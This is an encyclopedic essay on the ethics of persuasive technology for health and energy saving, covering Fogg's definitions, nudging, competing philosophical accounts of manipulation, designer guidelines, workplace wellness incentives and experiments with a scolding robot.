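# Persuasive technology for health and energy saving: ethics and safeguards

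## How machines steer health and energy choices

Persuasive technology refers to interactive systems designed to change what people think or do. Examples include an app that prompts its users to walk more, a chatbot that coaches dieters, a display that shows a household its heating costs, and a slot machine with a lively voice-over. Health was one of its earliest uses. *Persuasive Technology*, a 2003 book by the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg, counts among the first examples the Body Awareness Resource Network, a program from the late 1970s that taught adolescents about smoking, drugs and exercise in the hope of changing their habits. By the mid-2000s, designers were also trying out appliance displays and computer games meant to cut energy use at home. Hardly anyone objects to these aims, but people disagree about when such systems leave the decision to their users and when they manipulate them.

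### Fogg's definition

Fogg introduced the field at a conference on human-computer interaction in 1997. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) proposed the word "captology", formed from "computers as persuasive technologies", for the area where computing and persuasion overlap. One early example was a CD-ROM that entices children to eat more fruit and vegetables. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviour.

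Persuasion is an attempt to influence people, so it requires intent. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas without persuading them. Machines have no intentions of their own either, so on Fogg's account a computer's intent can only come from people. A designer may build it in, as in some video games made to teach children good health habits. Someone may give the device to another person for a purpose, like a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier. Or people may use the technology on themselves, for instance by buying a calorie counter to change how they eat. The same step counter can therefore raise different questions depending on whether its wearer bought it or an employer handed it out.

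Fogg's 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* defines persuasive technology as "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". The moral condition is in its definition of persuasion, an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour "without using coercion or deception". Persuasion therefore implies that people change voluntarily rather than by force. When Fogg's students brought in banner adverts that falsely warned users about their computers as examples of persuasion, Fogg classed them as deception, regardless of how many people clicked.

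In 1998, designers of persuasive computers were expected to avoid deception and to respect privacy and personal freedom, but a computer that deceived its users still counted as persuasive. By 2003, the definition excluded systems that deceive. IJsselsteijn, de Kort and colleagues kept this exclusion in *Persuasive Technology for Human Well-Being* (2006), and several later definitions also include it.

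Because Fogg's definition excludes force and deception, anyone who calls a product persuasive technology is already claiming that it neither forces nor deceives its users, which is just what a critic would want to check. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, draws instead on a later definition that includes technology working for or against its users' interests. This neutral definition is more useful for judging real systems because it separates whether somebody designed a system to change behaviour from whether it does so acceptably. Fogg's definition also doesn't rule out influence that bypasses a person's judgement without force or deception, and much of the argument about well-meant systems concerns such influence.

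### The means of influence

In a hypothetical example, Ruth uses an app to count her steps and wants to walk 8,000 a day. The simplest thing the app can do is give her information and feedback, such as showing at four in the afternoon that she has walked 5,200 steps. Fogg's heart-rate monitor, which sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range, works the same way. So does a display that shows a household's energy consumption at the moment someone turns up the heater, an example from IJsselsteijn and colleagues. Feedback shows people a fact they could not easily have seen, and they still have to decide what to do about it.

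A reminder gives people information they already have. If it works, it does so because it arrives when they are about to make a choice. For example, Ruth already knows she can walk home from work, but her phone suggests it at half past five, when she usually leaves.

Machines also use praise and blame. At 8,000 steps the screen shows "Well done, Ruth", and after an inactive Sunday it shows "You let yourself down today". Neither message gives any information about walking. Fogg observed in 1998 that users seem to respond to computers as social actors when the machines take on a voice, a character or a role such as coach. The vegetable CD-ROM relied on this response by having a cartoon guide praise children for eating well.

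Comparison with others also draws on social feeling, but it includes a fact, or at least should. For example, Ruth reads that most people her age in her town walked further than she did this week. *When is green nudging ethically permissible?* (DesRoches, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar environmental example of hotels telling guests that other guests reuse their towels.

A default is whatever happens if the user does nothing. Suppose Ruth's daily step target rises by 500 each month unless she switches the increase off. She can do so at any time, but she has to notice the setting and make the effort to change it. Energy suppliers also use defaults when they run opt-out programmes, in which they enrol customers automatically in a green tariff and let them leave.

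Rewards are simpler. Ruth collects points for her steps and exchanges them for a shopping voucher. *Digital health promotion* (Koh, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2021) describes a Singaporean app, H365, that offers several tiers of rewards and guarantees participants a win.

The last means is conversation. Ruth types that she is too tired to go out, and a language model, an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, replies with sympathy and suggests ten minutes round the block. The model can use all the other means in the conversation and also answer her objections one by one. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. That result covers models that researchers had tested by late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

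These methods rely on Ruth's reasoning to very different degrees. A step count gives her something to reason with, while a rising default works best when she doesn't think about it. The methods can also do harm. *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* warns that patients may suffer needless stress when they fail to follow an app's suggestion. A message that blames them seems more likely to cause this stress than a number on a screen.

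### What software adds

Parents, doctors and advertisers used all of these means long before computers did. IJsselsteijn and colleagues suggest that humans are still the strongest persuaders, because they can sense mood and timing and know by intuition when praise will help. Fogg's list of software's advantages includes persistence, anonymity, access to large stores of data and the ability to go where a human persuader would be unwelcome, such as the bedroom or the bathroom. Anonymity can benefit someone with an embarrassing condition, but the other advantages are more ambiguous.

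A human coach might see Ruth once a week and would have to rely on her account of the days in between, whereas her phone records every step, day and night, and can adapt to her. According to *The algorithmic patient*, current health platforms analyse step counts, sleep, diet and mood logs to pick the moment when a person is most receptive, and some adjust the frequency and tone of messages using reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from results which action to take in which situation. A friend who nags Ruth will eventually notice her irritation and stop, but the software keeps sending prompts until somebody changes the settings.

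Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, illustrates the difference with two ways of steering a driver. A speed hump is the same for everyone, so it slows down ambulances too. Google Maps follows the individual car and calculates a new route if the driver ignores a suggested turn. Neither compels the driver, but Google Maps keeps rearranging the choices it offers in response to what this driver and all the others do. Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for this kind of steering.

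Yeung also worries about scale. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a change to a large online service can reach millions of people at once. In one experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the emotions on display would change what they posted, and critics attacked the company for not telling them. In public health, the same reach is attractive. Koh and colleagues point out that most of the cost of health software lies in building it, and each further user adds little. Harmful designs can spread just as cheaply as effective ones. Koh and colleagues also note that the supply of apps has run far ahead of the evidence. More than 318,000 health apps were available in 2017, but a review of health promotion programmes delivered by app found only 12 randomised trials.

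### Nudges, coercion, autonomy and consent

A nudge shifts behaviour by changing how options appear, without removing any of them or changing their cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008 with examples such as a cafeteria that puts fruit in front of chocolate cake. Ruth's rising target is a nudge, but a voucher large enough to matter to her budget is not, because it changes what she gains by walking.

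Coercion is influence by force, by threat or by the removal of acceptable options. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, describes it as threatening and imposing penalties on a target that does not comply. If Ruth's health insurer threatened to cancel her policy whenever she missed her target, the app would become a means of coercion, even with the same friendly screen. Design can also force behaviour directly, as in Yeung's example of a car that will not start until its occupants fasten their seat belts.

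Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on reasons and goals they accept as their own. Yeung's model case is a competent, fully informed person who deliberates and can explain the choice with reasons they endorse. But people make many everyday decisions passively and without reflection, and defenders of nudging can fairly reply that a badly arranged cafeteria does not respect autonomy either. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* separates two complaints that critics often conflate. One is that a nudge disrespects a person's right to autonomy. The other, which its author considers the greater worry, is that nudges might weaken a person's capacity for autonomy. Ruth might have the second complaint if after three years she could no longer go for a walk unless her phone buzzed.

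People give informed consent when they agree freely and understand what they are agreeing to. *Creating a Basic Ethical Framework for Digital Lifestyle Interventions* stresses that giving people information is not enough, because they may know that they share data without knowing how much the software collects or how long the provider keeps it. *The role of behavioral nudges in sustaining public health engagement* reports interviews about the Saudi app Tawakkalna in which several experts described "implicit consent drift", where users forget what they first agreed to while the personalisation continues. For example, Ruth's tap on "accept" in January is weak evidence that she agrees to prompts the software has fitted to her moods by June.

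A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative. It need not involve a false statement. An app that detects that a user walks most when she feels lonely, and times its messages to those evenings, could manipulate her even if every message is true.

### Whose benefit

When Ruth installs the app to get fitter, or someone else downloads a program to quit smoking, the goal is their own and they can give it up. Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges on this ground, provided that the nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". The user's consent is then the main justification for the prompts. If Ruth decides that 8,000 steps a day is a silly goal, she no longer has that reason to want them.

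Now suppose that the city council sponsors the app and adds messages urging her to leave the car at home to cut emissions. Most of the benefit goes to other people. In *Nudging for others' sake*, van den Hoven (2020) argues that the "as judged by themselves" condition cannot justify nudges in such cases. The paper's example is influenza vaccination among healthcare workers, which mainly protects frail patients. On average, fewer than 30% of health professionals in European countries accept it. Employers send reminders, book appointments by default or offer cake to the best-vaccinated department. A reminder serves a nurse's own aim if she wants to protect her patients and keeps forgetting, but the employer needs some other justification for nudging a nurse who doubts that the vaccination is necessary.

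DesRoches and colleagues justify environmental nudges by the prevention of harm. If an activity harms third parties, an authority has a reason to reduce it whether or not the people responsible agree. Any loss of autonomy for the people nudged still counts, but it is weighed against the harm prevented rather than ruling the nudge out. Other things being equal, this makes a nudge to save energy easier to defend than a nudge to eat salad. The argument depends on the nudge working, however, since a message that changes nobody's driving prevents no harm. Van den Hoven also points out that even when the harm is real, there are usually several ways to avoid it. A nurse can wear a mask or stay at home when she feels ill. A household could likewise insulate the loft and keep its living room warm, so a system that pushes only for a lower thermostat has made that choice for the household.

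The public also seems to distinguish between nudges for health and nudges for the environment, and to accept the environmental ones less readily. *Nudging in the time of coronavirus?* cites earlier work by Hagman and colleagues in which people found nudges that benefit society less acceptable than nudges that benefit themselves. *Who accepts nudges?* examined nudges towards healthy and sustainable eating, and found that only autonomous motivation, meaning that people want the change for their own reasons, was consistently related to acceptance. If that holds more widely, an energy-saving programme will be most acceptable to households that already want to save energy and so need it least.

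Many programmes benefit both the user and the environment. A cooler living room lowers bills and emissions, and walking to work is good for Ruth and for the air in her street. DesRoches and colleagues call nudges with both benefits hybrids and set them aside, because what makes a purely green nudge permissible may not determine whether a hybrid is. Consent can be unclear because a sponsor can advertise the private benefit while pursuing the public one. If Ruth agreed to fitness prompts without knowing that the council pays for them to reduce traffic, she has not consented to that second purpose.

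## Tests for telling acceptable persuasion from manipulation

Suppose Ruth's walking app times its messages for evenings when she is lonely. At seven on a Sunday evening, it sends her this message: "Most people your age in your town have been out today. Ten minutes round the block?" The statement is true, Ruth can ignore it, and a walk would bring her closer to a target she chose herself. Whether the app has treated her acceptably depends partly on which account of manipulation is right.

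### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to work out what was affecting them. Manipulators can lie, for example, or play on mental shortcuts such as the habit of going along with the majority.

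Ruth knows that the app is there to get her walking. She doesn't know why the message came at seven on a Sunday, and she is unlikely to guess, because the software chose the time from a pattern it found in her data. Since the timing also exploits her loneliness, the prompt looks manipulative on this account. A line such as "You often walk when you've spent the day alone, so we're writing now" would probably fix that. Intention is harder to assess, because the developers may never have thought about loneliness and may only have set the software to find the times when prompts work.

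Susser and colleagues sort nudges in the same way. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people to think. Placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it influences customers without their awareness. They add that a large enough benefit may justify the manipulation.

Some manipulation is open, though. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case in which a father does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing. In a digital case, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, gets more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how they work and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.

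Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide an influence. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can allow for it as they would for any other influence. Someone who often tempts or guilts others openly may deserve to be called manipulative, but has not manipulated anyone who sees through it. This reply fits the case of a salesman whose trick the customer spots, but it fits Zaire's case badly because her expertise doesn't protect her.

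Klenk also objects that, on this reply, influence stops being manipulation once the victim uncovers it, so a lucky guess by the victim would clear the manipulator. The obvious remedy would then be to educate the public rather than to restrain manipulators. Defenders could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, which deals with the lucky guess but not with Janice's father, who hides nothing. Under either definition, an app that openly nags its users twelve times a day would not count as manipulative.

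### Indifference to a person's reasons

Klenk's own account defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method of influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a target to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator wants a method that works and would have used it even if it showed the target no reason at all.

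Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he changed the word to "indifferent" because many manipulators plan with great care. He also restated the account in terms of function, so that it covers software that has no intentions. For example, a video site's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching, and whether a clip gives them a reason to watch does not affect its selection.

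Ruth's app picked Sunday evening because prompts at that time produced the most steps. The choice did not depend on whether the message would help her see a reason to walk, so the prompt is manipulative on this account too, even if nobody meant to exploit her loneliness. Telling Ruth about the timing would not be enough if the software kept choosing times in the same way. If the designers instead showed Ruth her step count at four in the afternoon because she could still do something about it then, they would be trying to give her a reason to walk. The same screen would be manipulative if they had picked it only because it beat eleven others in a test. Applying Klenk's test therefore requires design documents, or at least knowledge of what the software optimises, and not just a look at the screen.

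The obvious objection to Klenk's account is that it counts too much as manipulation. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) gives the example of GlowCap, a pill bottle whose cap flashes orange when a tablet is due. On this account, the light is manipulative if its makers chose it only because it gets more people to take their tablets, which sounds absurd to a woman who bought the bottle to help her remember. Klenk accepts much of this. He says that parents often manipulate small children, and that officials who design nudges may care about people's reasons without caring whether the nudge reveals them.

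He replies that calling an act "manipulation" in his sense doesn't imply that it is wrong, and he suspects that manipulating young children often isn't. He also concedes, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, that his account could class too many AI systems as manipulative. His reply is consistent, but it makes the test less useful to designers, who can learn that a prompt is manipulative and still not know whether to remove it.

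### Induced mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what happens in the target's mind. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. In 2025 he broadened his account to define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

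On this account, whether the app manipulates Ruth depends on what the Sunday message leads her to think or feel. If she correctly thinks that a walk would do her more good than another hour on the sofa, she has made no mistake and the app has not manipulated her, however it chose the moment. But if she reads that other people have been out and feels like a failure for resting on a Sunday, her shame is out of proportion, and an app that relies on it manipulates her. Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whether the mental state must really be faulty or whether it is enough that the influencer regards it as faulty.

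*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) offers a counterexample from Shakespeare. Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. If she really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain that Iago had manipulated him into it. A defender can answer that Iago tried to make Othello believe something Iago himself thought was false. Only philosophers who judge what counts as a mistake by the influencer's own opinion can give that answer. Others would have to find a different mistake in Othello, perhaps that he was too jealous.

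Open pressure, such as nagging and emotional blackmail, is harder to explain as causing a mistake, because it doesn't seem to give people false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. Noggle answers that it makes people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. For example, Ruth thinks it best to rest, but gets up to walk when her phone buzzes for the twelfth time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this answer will convince anyone. Ruth might also reasonably decide that walking for ten minutes is worth it to stop the buzzing, in which case the nagging would have worked without any mistake on her part.

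Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would object to the Sunday prompt because its timing is hidden, Klenk would object because the software is indifferent to Ruth's reasons, and Noggle might not object at all. It may not be necessary to choose between these views. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. For Ruth's prompt, the obvious candidates are the secrecy of the timing and the use of her loneliness, and a designer can remedy either.

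### The case for steering

The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify deliberate influence of the same kind. One common defence of nudges is that somebody has to decide how options appear, so they may as well use that influence well. For example, a surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with the example of Jones, a passenger on a crowded underground train. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

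An argument from self-control works better because it starts from the user's own plans. *Control, Personal Autonomy and Behaviour Change Technologies* (Nyholm, 2025) opens with a 2018 advert for the Apple Watch. A man on a couch sees another version of himself, whose watch shows a reminder to stand up. More and more active versions follow, including one who jogs with the message "behind target!" on his wrist. Nyholm takes the advert's message to be that the watch will give its wearer more self-control and so make him "a better you".

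This promise has some merit. In January Ruth decides to walk more, and she switches on the prompts because she knows she won't feel like walking on wet evenings in March. A prompt in March then helps her carry out her own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Someone who manipulates her into staying away seems to support her decision rather than undermine it. Even so, it would have been better to help her without manipulation. It would likewise be better for Ruth's app to avoid manipulation if a plain reminder would work as well.

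An advert is not evidence that the watch works as promised, and the argument covers only goals that users set for themselves. When the app raises the target every month, or picks the wording most likely to work on a particular evening, its developers gain more control. Ruth's January plan also shouldn't always take priority. If she has a sore knee by March, her decision to stay at home is better informed than the plan she made in January.

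Klenk and Hancock argue that manipulation and loss of autonomy are different, so someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If they are right, evidence that an app strengthens its users' self-control would not rule out manipulation.

A second defence of manipulative health campaigns is that they have opponents. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, describes an anti-smoking advert funded by California's health department. A man in evening dress lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him, but the cigarette wilts and she walks away. The voiceover says researchers now believe cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence. The advert plays on male fears and blurs the difference between a leading cause and a likely result. But the tobacco industry had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy, and Wilkinson thinks this makes a moral difference.

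The anti-smoking campaign might free smokers from the influence of the industry's marketing by jolting them into thinking for themselves or by making them wary of everybody's messages. Or it might replace one manipulation with another, so that smokers gave up because they were terrified of impotence. They would then be no more or less independent than when they smoked, but they would be healthier. Wilkinson thinks even this outcome is defensible if there is no way to free people from manipulation altogether, the health gain outweighs whatever they lose, and the campaign's methods are no worse than its opponents'. Lying about health effects, for example, is worse than showing a wordless cowboy in an advert, though both are bad.

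Wilkinson admits that nobody knows the long-run effects, and that manipulation may be disrespectful even when it leaves people better off. The defence also applies only when someone else is manipulating people in the opposite direction. It does not cover a breast-screening campaign that plays on mothers' guilt, because as far as he knows, no industry has been manipulating women into avoiding screening. It could cover an app that steers people away from late-night takeaways, because delivery companies send them offers at nine in the evening. It is harder to identify any opposing manipulation in the case of Ruth's walking app or a display that urges households to turn down the heating.

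### Persuasion that looks like information

Campaigners can also steer people while appearing only to inform them. Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, calls this sneaky persuasion and argues that public health bodies often use it and should stop. She defines persuasion as offering reasons selected to support the result the persuader wants, which distorts the overall picture. People who inform must also select, since nobody can include everything, but they choose what the audience would find relevant, given its values. They aim at an accurate understanding rather than a particular decision.

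One of Brown's examples is a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The two figures are not comparable, because the 25% is relative to the patient's previous risk, while the 0.1% is a share of all patients. If 4 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug, a 25% reduction brings this down to 3. The drug then prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury per 1,000 patients. Both original figures are true, but together they make the benefit look much more likely than the harm. Brown also criticises material that recommends cancer screening by giving the total number of cancer deaths, which is large and frightening but gives little indication of how much screening would lower the reader's own risk.

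Her objection rests on listeners' assumption that speakers will mention what is relevant. If a doctor describes the benefits of an assistive device at length and says nothing about its drawbacks, the patient will reasonably conclude that it has none worth mentioning. Readers trust official health material in the same way because of its neutral tone and its numbers, but it leaves out relevant information.

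Brown argues that health agencies should write for readers who trust them. Some people expect balance, partly because the style of the material encourages them to, and she thinks misleading them is worse than being honest with people who expect a sales pitch. One objection is that everybody knows health agencies want to change behaviour and reads their leaflets as sceptically as they would listen to a used-car dealer. Brown accepts that one-sided material is less bad for readers who do expect it.

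This criticism largely doesn't apply to California's advert, since nobody expects an advert showing a wilting cigarette to give a balanced review of the evidence. Brown says much the same of campaigns that shame drink-drivers, because they are open about their aim, though she does not claim that there is nothing wrong with them. The criticism may apply more strongly to health apps. Their charts and counters make them look like measuring instruments, so users like Ruth have little chance of noticing if the makers choose figures because they get people moving. Wilkinson's defence doesn't help much here, because a campaign can answer manipulative advertising without posing as a neutral source.

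### Rules for designers

Philosophers' definitions are of limited use to product designers, and several writers have proposed rules instead. Jacobs discusses an influential set of eight principles that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published in 1999. Under these principles, the motives behind a system and its intended outcome must be ones that would be acceptable if a person did the persuading. Designers must take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own, and closely examine any system that passes personal information to third parties. The system must not misinform people, even for a good purpose. This rules out a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight in the hope of preventing an eating disorder.

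The principle on disclosure is weaker. Designers should reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except when doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The exception is based on the plausible idea that people resist persuasion when they notice it, although only experiments can show how often that happens. But the exception excuses designers from disclosure in exactly the cases where the influence works because nobody notices it, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum regard as the mark of manipulation. Ruth's Sunday prompt could qualify for the exception, because the goal is her own fitness and the message might well fail if it mentioned that she was lonely.

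The remaining principle is a golden rule: designers should never use persuasion on others that they would not accept themselves. Jacobs objects that not all users are like designers. Someone with an easy relationship with food may enjoy winning badges in a calorie-counting app, while a user with an eating disorder may take them as encouragement to eat even less. The 1999 principles draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing who in society one will be, so in theory they take account of the user with the eating disorder. But designers can only imagine lives they know something about, so Jacobs wants them to find out from prospective users what they need.

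In 2011 the philosopher Andreas Spahn based guidelines for persuasive technology on discourse ethics, a theory that derives moral norms from the commitments people take on when they talk to each other. He places persuasion between convincing people by argument and manipulating them. He argues that users of persuasive systems should have agreed to the persuasion beforehand, or be likely to agree if asked. The systems should also leave users as much autonomy as possible and, ideally, aim to make their own persuasion unnecessary. This last requirement is unusual, and it conflicts with the interests of companies that sell subscriptions. An app that met it would send a user fewer prompts as her evening walk became a habit, and its developer would count it as a success if she deleted the app and kept walking.

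In *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, Smids (2012) regards whether users change voluntarily as the most important ethical question about persuasive technology. A change is involuntary if users are controlled by force or credible threat, or by influence that they are unaware of and cannot control. To judge whether a change is voluntary, an assessor has to ask whether external influences control the user and whether the user acts intentionally. When Ruth puts on her shoes after the Sunday message, she acts intentionally. It is less clear whether the message controls her, because she knew nothing about the timing but could easily have stayed on the sofa.

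Jacobs proposes three conditions that give a firmer answer. The technology must never significantly block or burden the user's options. It must make her aware that it is trying to persuade her and how. It must also serve her interests and fit her own goals. Defaults, emotional appeals and even peer pressure can count as persuasion if they meet these conditions, since Jacobs does not insist on rational argument. The Sunday prompt leaves Ruth's options open and fits her goal, but it does not make her aware of the means it uses.

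Jacobs suggests meeting the conditions by asking users for four separate consents. An app that helps people drink less would first ask whether the user agrees to the goal, such as two units of alcohol a week. It would then ask whether she agrees to the means, such as recording her own drinking, to the kind of contact, such as up to five text messages a day, and to the company's use and storage of her data. Each question would offer "yes", "no" and "more info", and users could change their answers at any time.

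The procedure is a clear improvement on one long page with an "OK" button. It also deals with a problem peculiar to technology meant to change people, which is that a changed person may no longer agree to what she accepted at the start. A reviewer pointed out to Jacobs that easy withdrawal makes it harder to keep users going long enough to change a habit. She answers that voluntary use comes first. She also concedes that people often don't read or understand what they agree to, and hopes that short questions will help. But even four well-written questions may not be enough for software that keeps learning, because when Ruth signed up, the software had not yet found the pattern it would later use.

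The requirement to fit the user's own goals causes a different difficulty for energy saving. A home display might show a request to turn down the heating for the sake of the climate, with a full explanation of what the system is doing and an off switch. If the household doesn't care about emissions, the display fails Jacobs's conditions, although a neighbour could make the same request without manipulating anyone. Jacobs deliberately discusses only systems that serve the user's own interests, so her conditions need an addition before they can be used to judge programmes that mainly benefit other people. That addition could be the prevention of harm, which DesRoches and colleagues use to defend green nudges.

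In 2017 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, also opened a project, P7008, to write a standard for ethically driven nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. The project's scope describes nudges as overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than the usual meaning, and it makes manipulation a kind of nudge rather than its opposite. Designers cannot comply with a standard until the IEEE publishes it, and even then compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

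### When refusal costs money

At work, the most pressing question is usually whether people can say no. Suppose Ruth's employer hands out step trackers and charges anyone who refuses one an extra $150 a month for health insurance. Ruth may even want to walk more. Because the employer has explained the scheme and hidden nothing, it is not manipulation on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account.

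Under Smids's test, the doubt concerns external control, since Ruth would put on the tracker intentionally. The extra charge is a credible threat, but it may not be strong enough to control her decision. A charge of $150 a month could decide the matter for a cleaner but have little effect on a director. Kligman and Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count an incentive as coercive only if it is so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. By that standard the scheme may not coerce even the cleaner. Jacobs's conditions are stricter, because they rule out anything that significantly burdens an option, and $1,800 a year is a significant burden on most wages. Calling the money a discount makes no difference. If the employer raises everybody's premium by $150 a month and refunds those who wear the tracker, a worker who refuses still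 loses the same amount.

Jacobs describes similar traps. An employee who stops using a device that her employer paid for may have to repay the cost. Someone returning to work after a severe burnout may no longer want the app that guides her return, but fear that giving it up will complicate matters. The 1999 principles also address privacy. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander contrasted a sink that tells children off for leaving the tap running with one that reports to a restaurant owner which employees have washed their hands. A step tracker that Ruth buys for herself is like the first sink, but it becomes like the second if its data go to her manager.

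In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), an American court considered when an incentive stops a choice from being free. US law restricts when employers can ask workers for medical information, but makes an exception for voluntary health programmes. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, issued rules under which a programme could count as voluntary even if refusing cost a worker up to 30% of the price of individual health insurance. For insurance costing $6,000 a year, the limit was $1,800, the same as Ruth's charge. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued over the rules.

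In August 2017 the federal district court in Washington held that the Commission had not adequately explained why a 30% incentive left the choice voluntary. The Commission had largely taken the figure from health insurance rules that served another purpose, and it had no data or analysis to support that level or any other. The court left the rules in place at first, but in December 2017 it ordered the incentive provisions to lapse at the start of 2019.

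The judgment suggests that a regulator cannot make a programme voluntary by picking a percentage for the penalty, and should have some evidence of how the penalty for refusing affects people's choices, particularly those of people on low pay. Smids's test requires the same evidence, and anyone would need it to describe Ruth's scheme honestly as optional. The court did not rule that a 30% penalty was coercive or say what size of penalty would be acceptable. The case concerned medical information, so the judgment doesn't automatically apply to an employer that collects only step counts.

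### What writers on healthcare nudges agree on

*Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* (Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies on the ethics of nudging in healthcare, published between 2013 and 2023 and selected from 553 records found in English and Chinese databases. Concerns about autonomy appeared in 22 of the studies. Four dealt with informed consent and transparency, two with fairness, and one with the risk of harm.

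Researchers in the studies generally preferred nudges that prompt people to reflect, rather than ones that work automatically, such as defaults, especially in clinical settings. Shang and colleagues conclude from the literature as a whole that an acceptable nudge is transparent, leaves people a real way to opt out, exerts no more influence than its purpose warrants and does not disadvantage vulnerable groups. They also recommend independent oversight, and expiry dates for defaults with a strong influence.

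These conditions overlap a good deal with Jacobs's, which offers some reassurance to a designer who wants a checklist, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The 22 studies that discuss autonomy don't necessarily share a view of it, and Shang and colleagues call transparency a central benchmark although only four of the studies discuss it. The review is also careless in places. Its text counts eight American studies, but its table lists five. Most of the 23 works are conceptual arguments rather than studies of real patients, and work on digital nudges was scarce before 2020. The review therefore records what ethicists require of a nudge but offers little evidence on whether nudges that meet those requirements protect people's autonomy.

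## Social pressure to save energy: a scolding robot and the home energy report

Evidence on social pressure is unusually good for energy saving, because meters record how much energy people use and utilities can send a message to thousands of randomly chosen households. The earliest experiments in this section measured only what people did afterwards, but a later one also measured how many people would rather not have received the message.

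### A robot that praises and blames

Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands asked people to programme a simulated washing machine for tasks such as washing four very dirty jeans, and to save energy. Some participants had only a small indicator of the electricity their settings would use. Others had an iCat, a Philips robot shaped like a stylised cat's head, which moved its lips and eyebrows and played recorded speech. It had six positive and six negative reactions, ranging from "fantastic" to "awful".

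*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews four of these experiments. The first had 33 participants in three conditions, and each participant completed ten washing tasks. People with the robot saved more energy than people with the indicator. Blame also changed people's next choice more than praise did, especially when it came from the robot.

The first experiment compared a verdict, "Awful", with a number, so perhaps any verdict would have worked as well. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the comparison group a verdict too. The screen turned red and a buzzer sounded after wasteful settings, or it turned green with a pleasant ring after economical ones. Each participant now got only praise or only blame. The robot still did better than the coloured screen, and blame still did better than praise, mainly when the robot delivered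 it. Praise even seemed to encourage some people to use more energy.

The third experiment, with 120 participants, varied the order of 16 washing tasks. Blame had a greater advantage when similar loads followed one another, presumably because people could apply what they had just learned. In the fourth, the researchers told some of the 73 students only to save energy and told the rest to get the clothes clean as well. On an index of how consumption changed from one choice to the next, the average was −0.16 after blame and −0.05 after praise. Praise lost much of its effect when participants also had to get the clothes clean, but blame did not. Midden and Ham suggest that praise makes people feel they have done enough about energy, so they turn to their other goal.

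*A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* (2014), a journal article from the same line of research, reports the same pattern in two experiments. These experiments probably overlap with the four above, so the article adds little independent support.

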